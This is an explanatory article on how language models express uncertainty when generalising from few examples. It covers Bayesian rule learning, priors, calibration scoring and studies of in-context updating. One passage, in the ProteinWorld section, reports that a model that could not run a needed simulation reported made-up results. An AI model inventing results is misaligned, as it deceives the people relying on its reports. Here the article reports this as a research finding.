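# How well language models express uncertainty when generalising from few examples

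## What do a few examples leave open, and how sure should one be?

Few-example generalisation is reasoning from a handful of observations to a rule, estimate or prediction that goes beyond them. People do it when they learn a new word from two or three uses. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do it when a user types in a few cases and asks what comes next. These models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The examples in the prompt change a model's predictions but not its weights, the internal numbers set during training. Researchers call this in-context learning.

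A few examples rarely settle which rule is correct. When several incompatible rules fit every observation, which philosophers call underdetermination, someone can reason without fault and still be wrong about the next case. It therefore matters whether a model's answer reflects the fact that other rules remain possible, and whether the answer changes sensibly when the evidence changes a little. To judge either, a researcher needs some account of how much confidence the examples justify. Probability theory provides one, but it requires assumptions.

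Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models*, treat the non-uniqueness of answers as a main characteristic of inductive reasoning. For example, they accept both (−1)^n and cos(nπ) as answers for the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1. But those formulas agree at every whole number, so they are two ways of writing one rule. The harder cases involve rules that agree on every example so far but differ on later ones.

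### Two rules for three numbers

Suppose a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, including 16, 2 and 32. The rules "even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit these examples. Both rules include 64, but only "even numbers" includes 10.

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum gave eight people puzzles of this kind and compared their answers with those of a Bayesian model. The model starts with a hypothesis space, the set of rules the reasoner considers possible before seeing any examples. Each rule has a prior, its probability at that stage, and a likelihood, the probability of getting these examples if the rule were true. Multiplying the two for each rule, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each rule given the examples.

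posterior(h) = prior(h) × likelihood(h) ÷ the sum of prior × likelihood over all rules

Tenenbaum's hypothesis space held 5,083 rules. Of these, 5,050 were intervals of consecutive numbers, such as 15 to 24, and the rest were mathematical properties such as "odd", "prime" or "multiple of ten". He gave each group half of the prior probability.

Tenenbaum assumed that the program draws its examples at random from the numbers it accepts. Under a rule with |h| members, each member then has a 1/|h| chance of being drawn, and n independent draws have a likelihood of 1/|h|^n. The range contains 50 even numbers and 6 powers of two, leaving out 1. The single example 16 therefore has a likelihood of 1/50 under "even" and 1/6 under "powers of two", a ratio of about 8 in favour of the narrower rule. After three examples that fit both rules, the ratio is (50/6)^3, or about 579. He calls this the size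 principle: among rules that fit, smaller ones gain on larger ones, and the gain grows exponentially with the number of examples. Intuitively, the examples would be a coincidence under the larger rule, because three random even numbers would all be powers of two only about once in 579 tries.

The exact figure depends on small decisions. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, count seven powers of two because they include 1, which lowers the factor to about 364. Turning either figure into a degree of belief also requires a prior. If the two rules are equally likely at first and no others are considered, "powers of two" ends with a probability of 0.998. If a reasoner initially thinks "even numbers" is a thousand times more likely, the same three numbers raise the probability of "powers of two" to only 0.37.

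To predict whether the program accepts a new number, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that include it. If the two rules start out equally probable, 10 gets a probability of 0.002. The number 64 gets a probability of 1 because both rules include it, so a confident and correct answer about 64 is no evidence that anyone has identified the rule.

How much uncertainty remains depends on which examples are given, not only on how many. Tenenbaum's participants, shown 16, 8, 2 and 64, rated nearly every other number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it was not. Shown 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave graded ratings that fell below one half about two or three numbers outside the range of the examples. Tenenbaum's model explains the difference by treating the examples as random draws. The first four are more than 4,800 times as likely to be drawn from the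 powers of two as from the even numbers. The second four are only 2.4 times as likely to be drawn from "16 to 23" as from "15 to 24", and many other intervals fit almost as well.

Tenenbaum also tested two simpler versions of the model. One ignored the size of the rules and checked only whether they fitted, and the other gave all the probability to the smallest rule that fitted. The full model explained 91% of the variation in people's ratings, the version without sizes 74%, and the single-rule version 47%. Committing to one rule works when that rule is much more probable than the others, but otherwise it ignores the uncertainty. Researchers have since given the number task to language models. *CogGym* (2026) highlights one case where models and people differed. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, two of 11 people accepted 41, while every run of every model did.

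### Where the examples came from

The factor of 579 holds only if the program drew its examples from the numbers it accepts. Suppose instead that a user typed in 16, 2 and 32 without regard to the rule, and the program answered "yes" each time. Those answers were certain under both "even numbers" and "powers of two", so the likelihood ratio is 1. The examples then leave the prior odds between those two rules unchanged, though they still rule out "odd numbers".

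Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, distinguish strong sampling, in which the examples come from the concept itself, from weak sampling, in which they are chosen independently of the concept. They argue that real evidence often lies between the two. For example, someone who wants to know how alcoholic beer is might come across two bottles of Victoria Bitter at 4.6%, a Tooheys New at 4.6% and a Coopers Pale Ale at 4.5%. If these were four random draws from all beers, they would be strong evidence that beer has between 4% and 5% alcohol. They are weaker evidence than that because two are the same beer and all four are Australian, while a Belgian Duvel, for instance, has 8.5%.

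Their model gives each example a probability θ of being a genuine random draw from the concept. The likelihood of one example under a fitting rule becomes (1 − θ)/100 + θ/|h| when there are 100 possible numbers. For the three numbers 16, 2 and 32, the advantage of "powers of two" then runs as follows:

| Share of examples that count as random draws (θ) | Advantage of "powers of two" after three examples |
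|---|---|
| 1 (strong sampling) | 579 |
| 0.5 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 13 |
| 0 (weak sampling) | 1 |

In two experiments with simple one-dimensional tasks, Navarro and colleagues found that most people's answers fitted some mixture, but that the mixture varied widely from person to person. There is therefore no standard human mixture for a language model to copy.

People who write prompts seldom say how they picked their examples. One system might treat the three numbers as random draws and report a probability of 0.998 for "powers of two", while another might treat them as arbitrary test inputs and report 0.5. Both could have done the arithmetic correctly. A reader who sees only these figures cannot tell that they rest on different assumptions about how the numbers were chosen, so she cannot correct the answer even if she knows which assumption is right.

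### Three successes in three trials

The unknown is often a rate rather than a rule, such as how often a new machine works. If the machine has worked three times out of three, the observed frequency is 100%, but three trials are too few to be certain that it will work the fourth time.

Let p be the machine's true success rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of s successes and f failures in a given order is p^s × (1 − p)^f. The Beta distributions are a convenient family of priors for p, with density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), where a and b set the shape. The updated density is proportional to the product of these two expressions, so it is also a Beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + f in place of b. The probability of success in the next trial is the mean of this updated distribution, (a + s)/(a + b + s + f).

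With a = b = 1 the prior is uniform, so every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Three successes turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(4,1), and the probability of a fourth success is 4/5. Under Beta(4,1), the probability that the rate lies below x is x^4, which reaches 5% at x ≈ 0.47. After three successes and no failures, a reasoner who started from the uniform prior should therefore still allow a one-in-sixteen chance that the machine fails more often than it works.

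If the machine were instead an ordinary coin that had come up heads three times, few people would put the probability of another head at 80%, because they already know a good deal about coins. A prior concentrated near one half, such as Beta(50,50), expresses that knowledge. Three heads update it to Beta(53,50), which gives the next head a probability of 53/103, or about 0.51, although the observations are the same as for the machine. Statisticians also recommend different priors for someone who knows nothing. After the same three observations, the uniform prior gives 4/5, while Beta(½,½), another common choice, gives 7/8.

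More data would reduce the disagreement. After 300 successes in 300 trials, the uniform prior gives a probability of 0.997 that the next trial succeeds, and Beta(50,50) gives 0.875. After 3,000 successes in 3,000 trials, Beta(50,50) gives 0.98. With three observations, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, so "80%" or "51%" is hard to assess without knowing which prior was used.

Both calculations rest on further assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* lists them for the textbook case of drawing marbles from an urn: the observer recognises the colours correctly, the draws are independent, and each draw has the same probabilities. A machine that wears out violates the last assumption, and no choice of a and b can correct for that.

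### Why the data cannot supply the prior

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard argument that observations cannot settle which prior to use in 1955, with an invented colour word, "grue". As Scorzato (2025) defines it in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, an object is grue if someone observes it before some fixed future date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and so also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for the first emerald that someone digs up after the date.

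The two hypotheses give every observation to date the same likelihood, so their likelihood ratio is 1 whether one has seen three emeralds or three million. In the dispute over the machine and the coin, by contrast, the competing success rates predict different observations, and a long enough record brings the two reasoners closer to agreement. Data can't favour either of two hypotheses that predict the same observations, so anyone who expects future emeralds to be green already favoured that hypothesis before seeing any.

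Goodman argued that "grue" needs a date in its definition only because we start with "green" and "blue", so the date doesn't make it contrived. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Scorzato extends the point to simplicity in general. A scientist can always introduce a new symbol, Ξ, that packs all the assumptions of a theory into the single statement Ξ = 0, and every theory then looks equally simple. He thinks we can avoid this by comparing theories only in formulations whose basic quantities someone could measure directly, though by his own account no solution has won wide acceptance. His rule is meant only to describe which theories scientists prefer, and he declines to argue that theories chosen this way are more likely to be true.

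The number task has its own contrived rules, and the size principle favours them. "Exactly 2, 16 and 32, and nothing else" has three members and "powers of two" has six, so three random draws are (6/3)^3, or 8, times as likely under the contrived rule. Only a very low prior keeps it out. Tenenbaum left such rules off his list as psychologically implausible, and he based the list on what people find similar about the numbers 0 to 9. His posterior is therefore a standard that depends on ordinary human expectations about numbers as well as on the three examples. People who ask a language model about 16, 2 and 32 usually have those expectations in mind. Machine-learning researchers call assumptions of this kind inductive bias, and Chen and colleagues remark that a universal one is hard to find.

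### How much evidence stands behind a probability

A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. Someone who knows nothing about a possibly bent coin may give heads a probability of 0.5, and someone who has seen it land heads 500 times in 1,000 flips gives the same 0.5. The two estimates are equivalent for a bet on the next flip, but they should change by different amounts when new evidence arrives. If the next three flips are all heads, the first person, starting from a uniform prior, should move to 0.8 and the second to 0.501.

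One remedy is to report the whole posterior, or an interval from it. Another is to replace the single prior with an imprecise-probability model, which represents the reasoner's belief as a set of probability functions and gives the range of values across the set as the answer. According to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science article *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, the members of such a set start far apart when the situation is highly ambiguous and often converge as evidence accumulates. A simple version uses every Beta prior whose two parameters add up to 2. After s successes in n trials, the probability of another success then ranges from s/(n + 2) to (s + 2)/(n + 2).

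| Evidence | Next success, uniform prior | 90% interval for the success rate, uniform prior | Next success, across the set of priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 successes in 3 trials | 0.80 | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0.60 to 1 |
| 500 successes in 1,000 trials | 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.499 to 0.501 |

The range in the third column shows how uncertain a reasoner who has settled on a prior is about the rate, while the range in the last column shows how much the prediction depends on the choice of prior. Both ranges are wide when there is little evidence, and the first and third rows no longer look alike.

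Imprecise probabilities have a well-known difficulty, which philosophers call inertia. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* credits Roger White and Aron Vallinder with the argument that reasoners who use them can become stuck in ambivalence whatever they observe. In the Beta example, suppose the set contains every Beta prior, however concentrated. Some of these priors are so concentrated on a low success rate that three successes barely change them, and others are equally concentrated on a high one. The range is still 0 to 1 after three trials, and it is no narrower after three million. The version in the table learns because it includes only weak priors. That restriction is an assumption that didn't come from the data, so imprecise probabilities make the dependence on the prior visible but don't remove it.

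Language models can report ranges too. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) asked models for the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible one for each candidate answer. The aim is to separate indifference from ignorance. If a model gives England and Wales 0.5 each, it may have good evidence that the two are evenly matched, or no evidence at all. The paper's summary measure, in its simple form, is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. This leaves 0.1 unaccounted for if the lower probability for each country is 0.45, and 0.8 if it is 0.1.

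In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 mini had to infer a rule for scrambling letters from example pairs. It made fewer errors as the number of pairs grew. The uncertainty measured from its intervals fell along with the errors, but its ordinary single confidence figure still showed too much uncertainty. The result is encouraging, but part of the work used 80 example pairs, which is well beyond a few, and the intervals are still only the model's reports about itself. Yang and colleagues concede that they assume such reports are roughly rational and cannot fully verify this.

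### Where a model's uncertainty appears

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but it has no list of rules with priors that a researcher could inspect. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) use these token probabilities to describe in-context learning in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*. A prompt contains n pairs of queries and responses, then a new query, and the token probabilities define a distribution over possible responses to it. If the order of the pairs made no difference to the model, de Finetti's theorem would guarantee that its predictions match those of a reasoner who starts with some prior over hidden explanations and updates on the pairs by Bayes' rule. If order matters a little, this description holds approximately.

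Even a perfect match would not show that the implied prior suits the task. Jesson and colleagues illustrate this with small transformers (the type of network that language models use) trained on known kinds of data. One that had learned to expect straight lines made confident but wrong predictions when given points from a curve, while one that expected curves was needlessly unsure when given points from a straight line. They describe a model as a choice that its user should be ready to criticise.

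A model's output can show uncertainty in three places, which researchers measure in different ways. For example, a model might be asked whether the program that accepted 16, 2 and 32 also accepts 10.

- The predictive probability is what the model assigns to "yes" as its next token. A researcher who cannot see token probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers.
- The stated confidence is a number or grade that the model reports on request, such as "90% sure".
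- The wording is the language of the answer itself. "The rule is powers of two, so no" sounds certain; "probably not, though even numbers would fit as well" contains a hedge, the word "probably", and also names the rival rule.

The probability a model gives an answer, the confidence it reports and the hedging in its wording can disagree. A model can answer "no" in seven samples out of ten, report 95% confidence when asked, and write a sentence without any hedge. The three can also concern different things, since "95% sure" might refer to the rule, to the answer about 10 or to the quality of the reasoning. A low token probability for "yes" may reflect a preference for longer phrasings such as "I think it does" rather than doubt about the number. A finding about one of the three therefore needs a separate test before it can be applied to the others.

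### Calibration and how to score it

When the rule, the prior and the sampling are all known, a researcher can compute the posterior and compare it with the model's confidence in each case. Most tests lack that information, so researchers have only a record of many answers, each with a confidence and marked right or wrong. Calibration applies only to a set of answers. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

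The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)^2, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better for both measures.

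Suppose a model infers ten rules, five with 90% confidence and five with 60% confidence, and gets three right in each group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the expected calibration error is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. The first group contributes 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 to the Brier sum, and the second contributes 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20. The Brier score is therefore 2.85/10 = 0.285.

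A model that answered just as well but gave 60% confidence every time would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. Its confidence would be of little use, though, because it would be the same for right and wrong answers. Suppose another model gave 80% confidence for five answers, four of them right, and 40% for the other five, two of them right. Its calibration error would also be zero, but its Brier score would improve to 0.20 because its confidence varies with correctness. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence drops when its answers are more likely to be wrong.

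Small tests are noisy. If a model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, it will still get three or fewer right in about 8% of tests with five such answers, so the gap of 0.3 in the example could be bad luck. The calibration error also depends on where the researcher puts the bin edges, and overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out within a wide bin.

In few-example tasks, the right level of confidence also depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose a tester tosses a coin to choose between "even numbers" and "powers of two", then draws three numbers at random from the chosen set. When the numbers are 16, 2 and 32, "powers of two" is the true rule 99.8% of the time, so a model that assigns it 99.8% probability is calibrated. A second tester wants an ambiguous puzzle, so he chooses 16, 2 and 32 because they fit both rules, and only then tosses the coin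 for the answer. The prompt is the same, but "powers of two" is now right half the time, and a model that assigns it 99.8% probability is badly overconfident. Researchers who build ambiguous items on purpose work like the second tester, but the prompt alone gives a model no way to distinguish the two methods.

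## Do a model's predictions reflect how little data it has seen?

The more data a prediction rests on, the less the next observation should move it. Researchers can test a language model for this without asking it to state its confidence, by adding observations to the prompt one at a time and reading the model's predictive probability after each. Under the Beta update with a uniform prior, the fourth coin flip should move the predicted chance of heads one sixth of the way towards the newest result, and the 301st flip should move it 1/303 of the way.

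### Coin flips in the prompt

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, ran this kind of test on small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. They needed the models' token probabilities, which they could not get from closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. For most models, they tested both the base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests.

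One test of each model's prior used 50 unfinished sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". The probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word were rescaled to add up to 1. Every model favoured heads, some heavily. This method gives only the average of the implied prior, so it can't distinguish a model whose estimate would stay at 70% heads through a hundred flips from one whose estimate would move away from 70% after two.

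Gupta and colleagues then described a biased coin in sentences of the form "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." This had little effect on the base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever X was. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when X was 0 or 100.

Showing a model actual flips improved its predictions more than describing the coin did. When the prompt listed results from a biased coin, as few as three flips brought the predictions clearly closer to the coin's true rate, though they did not fully match it even after 100 flips. Larger models did not do better. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model's predictions were often further from the true rate than those of the smaller models.

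To see how predictions move from flip to flip, the researchers used sequences of 100 flips in which the coin changed halfway, from a 75% chance of heads to 25%. Ordinary Beta updating responds slowly to such a change because it counts the first flip as much as the latest. The models responded faster. Gupta and colleagues therefore fitted a version of the update that shrinks the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip:

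a ← γa + 1 if the flip is heads, otherwise γa

b ← γb + 1 if the flip is tails, otherwise γb

The predicted chance of heads is still a/(a + b), and γ = 1 gives the ordinary update. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B.

The paper concludes that the models broadly follow Bayesian updating, with a slight discount on old evidence, and that most of their errors come from poor priors. The evidence for poor priors is good, since the models favoured heads before they saw any flips. But the discount is not slight at the lower values of γ, because a reasoner that discounts old evidence never has more than the equivalent of 1/(1 − γ) flips to use, however many it sees. The table shows what the fitted formula implies for short sequences, starting from a uniform prior. These values are calculated from γ and are not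 the models' own answers.

| | Chance of heads after three heads | After three heads, then a tail | Most flips it can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update (γ = 1) | 0.80 | 0.67 | No limit |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base (γ = 0.88) | 0.83 | 0.65 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned (γ = 0.47) | 0.95 | 0.44 | 1.9 |

The base model's row is close to the ordinary update, so its discount hardly matters with only a handful of flips. It would matter after hundreds, because the model would still behave as if it had seen about eight. In the last row, each new flip moves the prediction just over halfway to the latest result, whether it is the fourth flip or the four-hundredth. A discount that strong also quickly reduces the prior's share of the total count. After three flips the share is only about 11%, compared with 40% under the ordinary update, so a bad prior cannot explain much of the error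 from then on.

The discount may be reasonable, since someone who suspects that a coin may change should give old flips less weight. The coin in these sequences did change, although the prompts did not say whether it could. However, the models differed widely in how much they discounted the same kind of sequence, and instruction tuning lowered γ for Llama and Gemma but raised it for Mistral.

### Forecasts that should agree with each other

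Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had earlier reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They studied exchangeable data, which is data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. A Bayesian reasoner who treats the data as exchangeable must satisfy the martingale property, which means that, given what it has seen so far, it assigns the same probability to an outcome on the next observation as on any later one.

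P(observation n + 1 is z, given the first n) = P(observation n + k is z, given the first n), for every k ≥ 1

With a uniform prior, the machine that has worked three times out of three has a 0.8 chance of working on the fourth trial. If it works, the chance for the fifth trial rises to 5/6, and if it fails, the chance falls to 4/6. The forecast for the fifth trial, made before the fourth, is therefore 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6, which is also 0.8. The reasoner expects the fourth trial to change this forecast but can't know in advance whether it will rise or fall.

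A language model can break this rule because it writes a fourth result before it writes the fifth. If its average forecast for the fifth trial came to 0.85, it would have become more confident because of a result it had made up. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination. They illustrate the danger with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a company used a model to fill in the other 50, its conclusion about the drug could depend on the order in which the model filled them in.

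The researchers tested for this property by giving language models a list of observations and having them continue it many times. They checked whether the average of the generated values stayed the same along each continuation, and whether a generated value was as strongly associated with the value right after it as with later ones. They ran the same checks on a standard Bayesian model and looked at whether the language models' results fell within its 95% range. The language models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

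| Data | Observations in the prompt | Generated values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes, with a rate of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 outside it at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| The same | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear departures for every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and disease, in words | 80 | 40 | Departures for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

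Repeated continuations give a more direct test of whether predictions reflect how much data the model has seen, because they help to separate two kinds of uncertainty. More data can remove *epistemic* uncertainty but not *aleatoric* uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no amount of context improves on a forecast of 50%. A single predictive probability mixes the two kinds. But if a model is uncertain how often a coin lands heads, some of its continuations should contain mostly heads and others mostly tails, whereas if it is certain of the rate, they should differ only by chance.

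Falck and colleagues estimated the coin's rate from each continuation and measured the spread of the middle half of these estimates. They made each continuation half as long as the list of observed flips. For a Bayesian reasoner, quadrupling the data should then roughly halve the spread. The spread fell more slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident on small samples. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came close to the Bayesian rate.

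*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) argues that continuations alone make it hard to distinguish a change in the model's underlying probabilities from a sampling artefact, and proposes following the token probabilities directly. For a related reason, Falck and colleagues gave more weight to failures on short continuations. If a model has a small chance of going wrong at each step, a long continuation will probably go wrong somewhere.

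### Whether the coin results conflict

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. On two-outcome data, Falck and colleagues also found most models close to Bayesian over short continuations. Their strongest evidence against the Bayesian account comes from longer continuations, normally distributed data and patient records, none of which Gupta and colleagues tested.

The two papers also use different standards. Gupta and colleagues test whether a Bayesian-style formula can reproduce the model's predictions after each real flip, and they expressly leave exchangeability aside, whereas Falck and colleagues require it. A reasoner with γ = 0.47 gives heads a probability of 0.44 after three heads and then a tail, but 0.92 if the tail comes first. The ordinary update gives 0.67 in both cases. A discounting formula may therefore fit a model well even though the model fails the stricter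 standard, because it does not treat the flips as exchangeable.

Yet the same discounting reasoner would pass the martingale test, even though it discards nearly all its data. Its new prediction is a weighted average of its old prediction and the latest flip. If it generates that flip itself, heads comes up with exactly the probability it predicted, so its prediction stays the same on average. The martingale property is necessary for Bayesian learning from exchangeable data, but it does not guarantee that predictions reflect the number of observations. The spread of the continuations and the size of each step are better evidence of whether they do.

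Only the coin-flip study, which used prompts of three flips, comes close to the few-example case. The martingale checks in the table used at least 50 observations.

### From broad rules to narrow ones

When the unknown is a rule rather than a rate, more data should narrow a model's generalisations. After seeing only 16, a model can reasonably accept many even numbers, but after 16, 2 and 32, the size principle favours powers of two. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested whether language models narrow their answers this way.

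The number task comes from a study in which 606 people judged whether a program that had produced certain numbers would also produce others. The task has 146 sets of one to four numbers, excluding sets that fitted only one rule, and 33 possible rules. A second task uses 500 well-known cities and 18 rules, such as "capital cities" or "cities in Africa". Each set in this task starts with one city and grows to four.

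The five models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each answered "yes" or "no" for one candidate at a time. The researchers then took the rules that fitted the examples, found the one that best matched the whole pattern of answers, and checked whether it was the smallest.

With a plain question, the models mostly failed to narrow. They matched the smallest rule about as often as random answers did, and more examples made little difference. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples. The share of "yes" answers in the number task shows how far some models were from sensible generalisation:

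| | Plain question | With two worked examples | With properties listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |

Llama said "yes" 85% of the time, compared with 24% for people and 12% for a Bayesian model that applies the size principle. A different assumption about how the program chose its examples would not justify Llama's rate, because even the broadest rules on the list, "odd" and "even", cover only half of the numbers.

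The last column shows results from a prompt that listed the relevant properties of each example and of the candidate, for instance that 96 is even, ends in 6 and is a multiple of 12. With this help, most models began to favour the smallest rule as the number of examples grew. GPT-4o closely matched people on the number task, Llama and Mistral improved mainly on cities, and Gemma showed no clear pattern. The prompt with two worked examples, each naming a rule before the answer, helped GPT-4o almost as much but helped some of the weaker models less.

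GPT-4o did poorly at first even though it could identify the relevant properties of numbers. When Padmanabhan and colleagues asked it directly whether particular numbers were even, prime or powers of two, it scored 0.98 out of 1, but it did not use these properties to compare rules until the prompt mentioned them. They conclude that models can narrow their answers once they have explicit access to the possible rules. However, listing the properties gives the model most of the hypothesis space, which it would have to generate on its own in ordinary use.

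This study directly addresses generalisation from few examples, but its measure of uncertainty is coarse. It treats a "yes" at 51% the same as a "yes" at 99%, so a model could match the smallest rule perfectly while being far too confident or not confident enough. The human benchmark is also coarse, because it records only the majority's answer.

### When the correct posterior is known

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked newer models for the whole posterior and compared it with a calculated one. The models had to write out probabilities, so the method is closer to stated confidence than to the coin-flip readings, although here the probabilities are the answer itself rather than the model's confidence in an answer.

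The probabilities that the models stated often broke the rules of probability when related questions were asked in separate chats. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would, which adds up to 105%. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in only 3 of the 30 test cases, and Gemma 4 31B did so in one.

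The main test, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins so that a model cannot rely on facts from its training data. It has five worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six experiments. The prompt gives the prior, the results so far, and the distribution of every property in every class. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one property exactly, so Bayes' rule gives an exact posterior.

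A smaller world with four proteins and equal priors shows the calculation. One experiment measures the Helix-Torsion Index and returns −1.47. The likelihood of this result is about 0.354 for the protein Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase, and almost zero for the other two. Dividing each likelihood by the total gives posteriors of 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Gemma 4 31B, answering without reasoning, gave 0.643 and 0.357. It correctly favoured Xylocorein and ruled out the other two proteins, but it was much too unsure. When it used its reasoning mode to write out intermediate steps before answering, it gave exactly 0.967 and 0.033.

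Filbry and colleagues measured such errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all candidates of p × log(p/q), where p is the correct probability and q is the model's. It is zero when the two agree and about 0.32 for Gemma's first answer. They chose it because it grows very large when a model gives almost no probability to a candidate that is still possible, and a reasoner who has ruled out the truth cannot recover it from later evidence.

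None of the five models tested without reasoning updated accurately. The researchers compared the final probability each model gave to the true answer with the probability from an exact Bayesian reasoner, and the gap rose above 30 percentage points for every model. The gap reflects more than inaccurate updating, because the Bayesian reasoner chose its own experiments and so worked from different evidence. The stronger models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing.

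Three of the five models have a reasoning mode, and turning it on brought the divergence in simple ProteinWorld close to zero, regardless of the number of experiments. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact reasoner throughout. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors or answers cut off when the model reached its length limit. The models also used thousands of tokens rechecking results that were already correct.

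Reasoning alone was not enough in a harder version, where the properties depend on one another and no simple formula gives the likelihood. The correct probabilities in this version are close estimates from 30,000 simulated samples per protein. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning called for a simulation, but the model could not run one and reported made-up results. It gave a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was about 0.261. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a valid simulation and gave 0.266.

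These striking improvements cast doubt on any general claim that language models cannot update on a few observations. But the ProteinWorld prompt supplies the list of candidates, their priors and the likelihoods. The models in the coin-flip and number tasks got those parts wrong, and someone who shows a model three examples and asks for the rule seldom provides them.

In Filbry and colleagues' other test, the game of 20 Questions, the model must guess one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions, and it draws up its own list of candidates. No exact posterior exists, so the researchers asked the model what the answer to each question would be for each animal, combined those answers by Bayes' rule, and compared the result with the model's direct judgement of how well the animal fitted all the answers so far. A model could therefore score well with false beliefs about animals if it applied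 them consistently. All three models did better with reasoning, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Part of that improvement could come from a change in measurement, because the researchers used token probabilities without reasoning and probabilities the model wrote out with reasoning.

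## Do models notice when several rules fit the same examples?

A model that is shown only 16, 2 and 32 has to come up with the possible rules itself. If it answers "powers of two", its rule fits, but we can't tell from the answer whether it also considered "even numbers". One good guess and a check against the examples are enough to find a rule that fits, but the model has to keep searching after that to find the others. It might also be able to list other rules when asked, yet never mention them otherwise.

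### Listing every hypothesis that fits

Chen, Lin and colleagues tested this search directly in *HypoSpace* (2026). They built puzzles small enough for a computer to list every hypothesis that fits the observations, and then asked models for one hypothesis after another. There are three kinds of puzzle:

- In the causal puzzles, the observations state which parts of a small network change when someone disturbs one part. The model proposes arrows between the parts that would produce those effects.
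- In the block puzzles, the model learns which squares of a grid look occupied from above. It proposes an arrangement of blocks, up to three layers high, in which no block floats.
- In the formula puzzles, the observations state whether a child has a trait, given whether each parent has it. The model proposes a logical formula, such as "mother and not father", that gives these results.

A program checks each answer against the observations. The number of requests usually equals the number of hypotheses that fit, so a model that never repeated itself or made a mistake would find them all. The benchmark has three measures:

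validity = answers that fit the observations ÷ all answers

uniqueness = answers that differ from every earlier answer ÷ all answers

recovery = different answers that fit ÷ all hypotheses that fit

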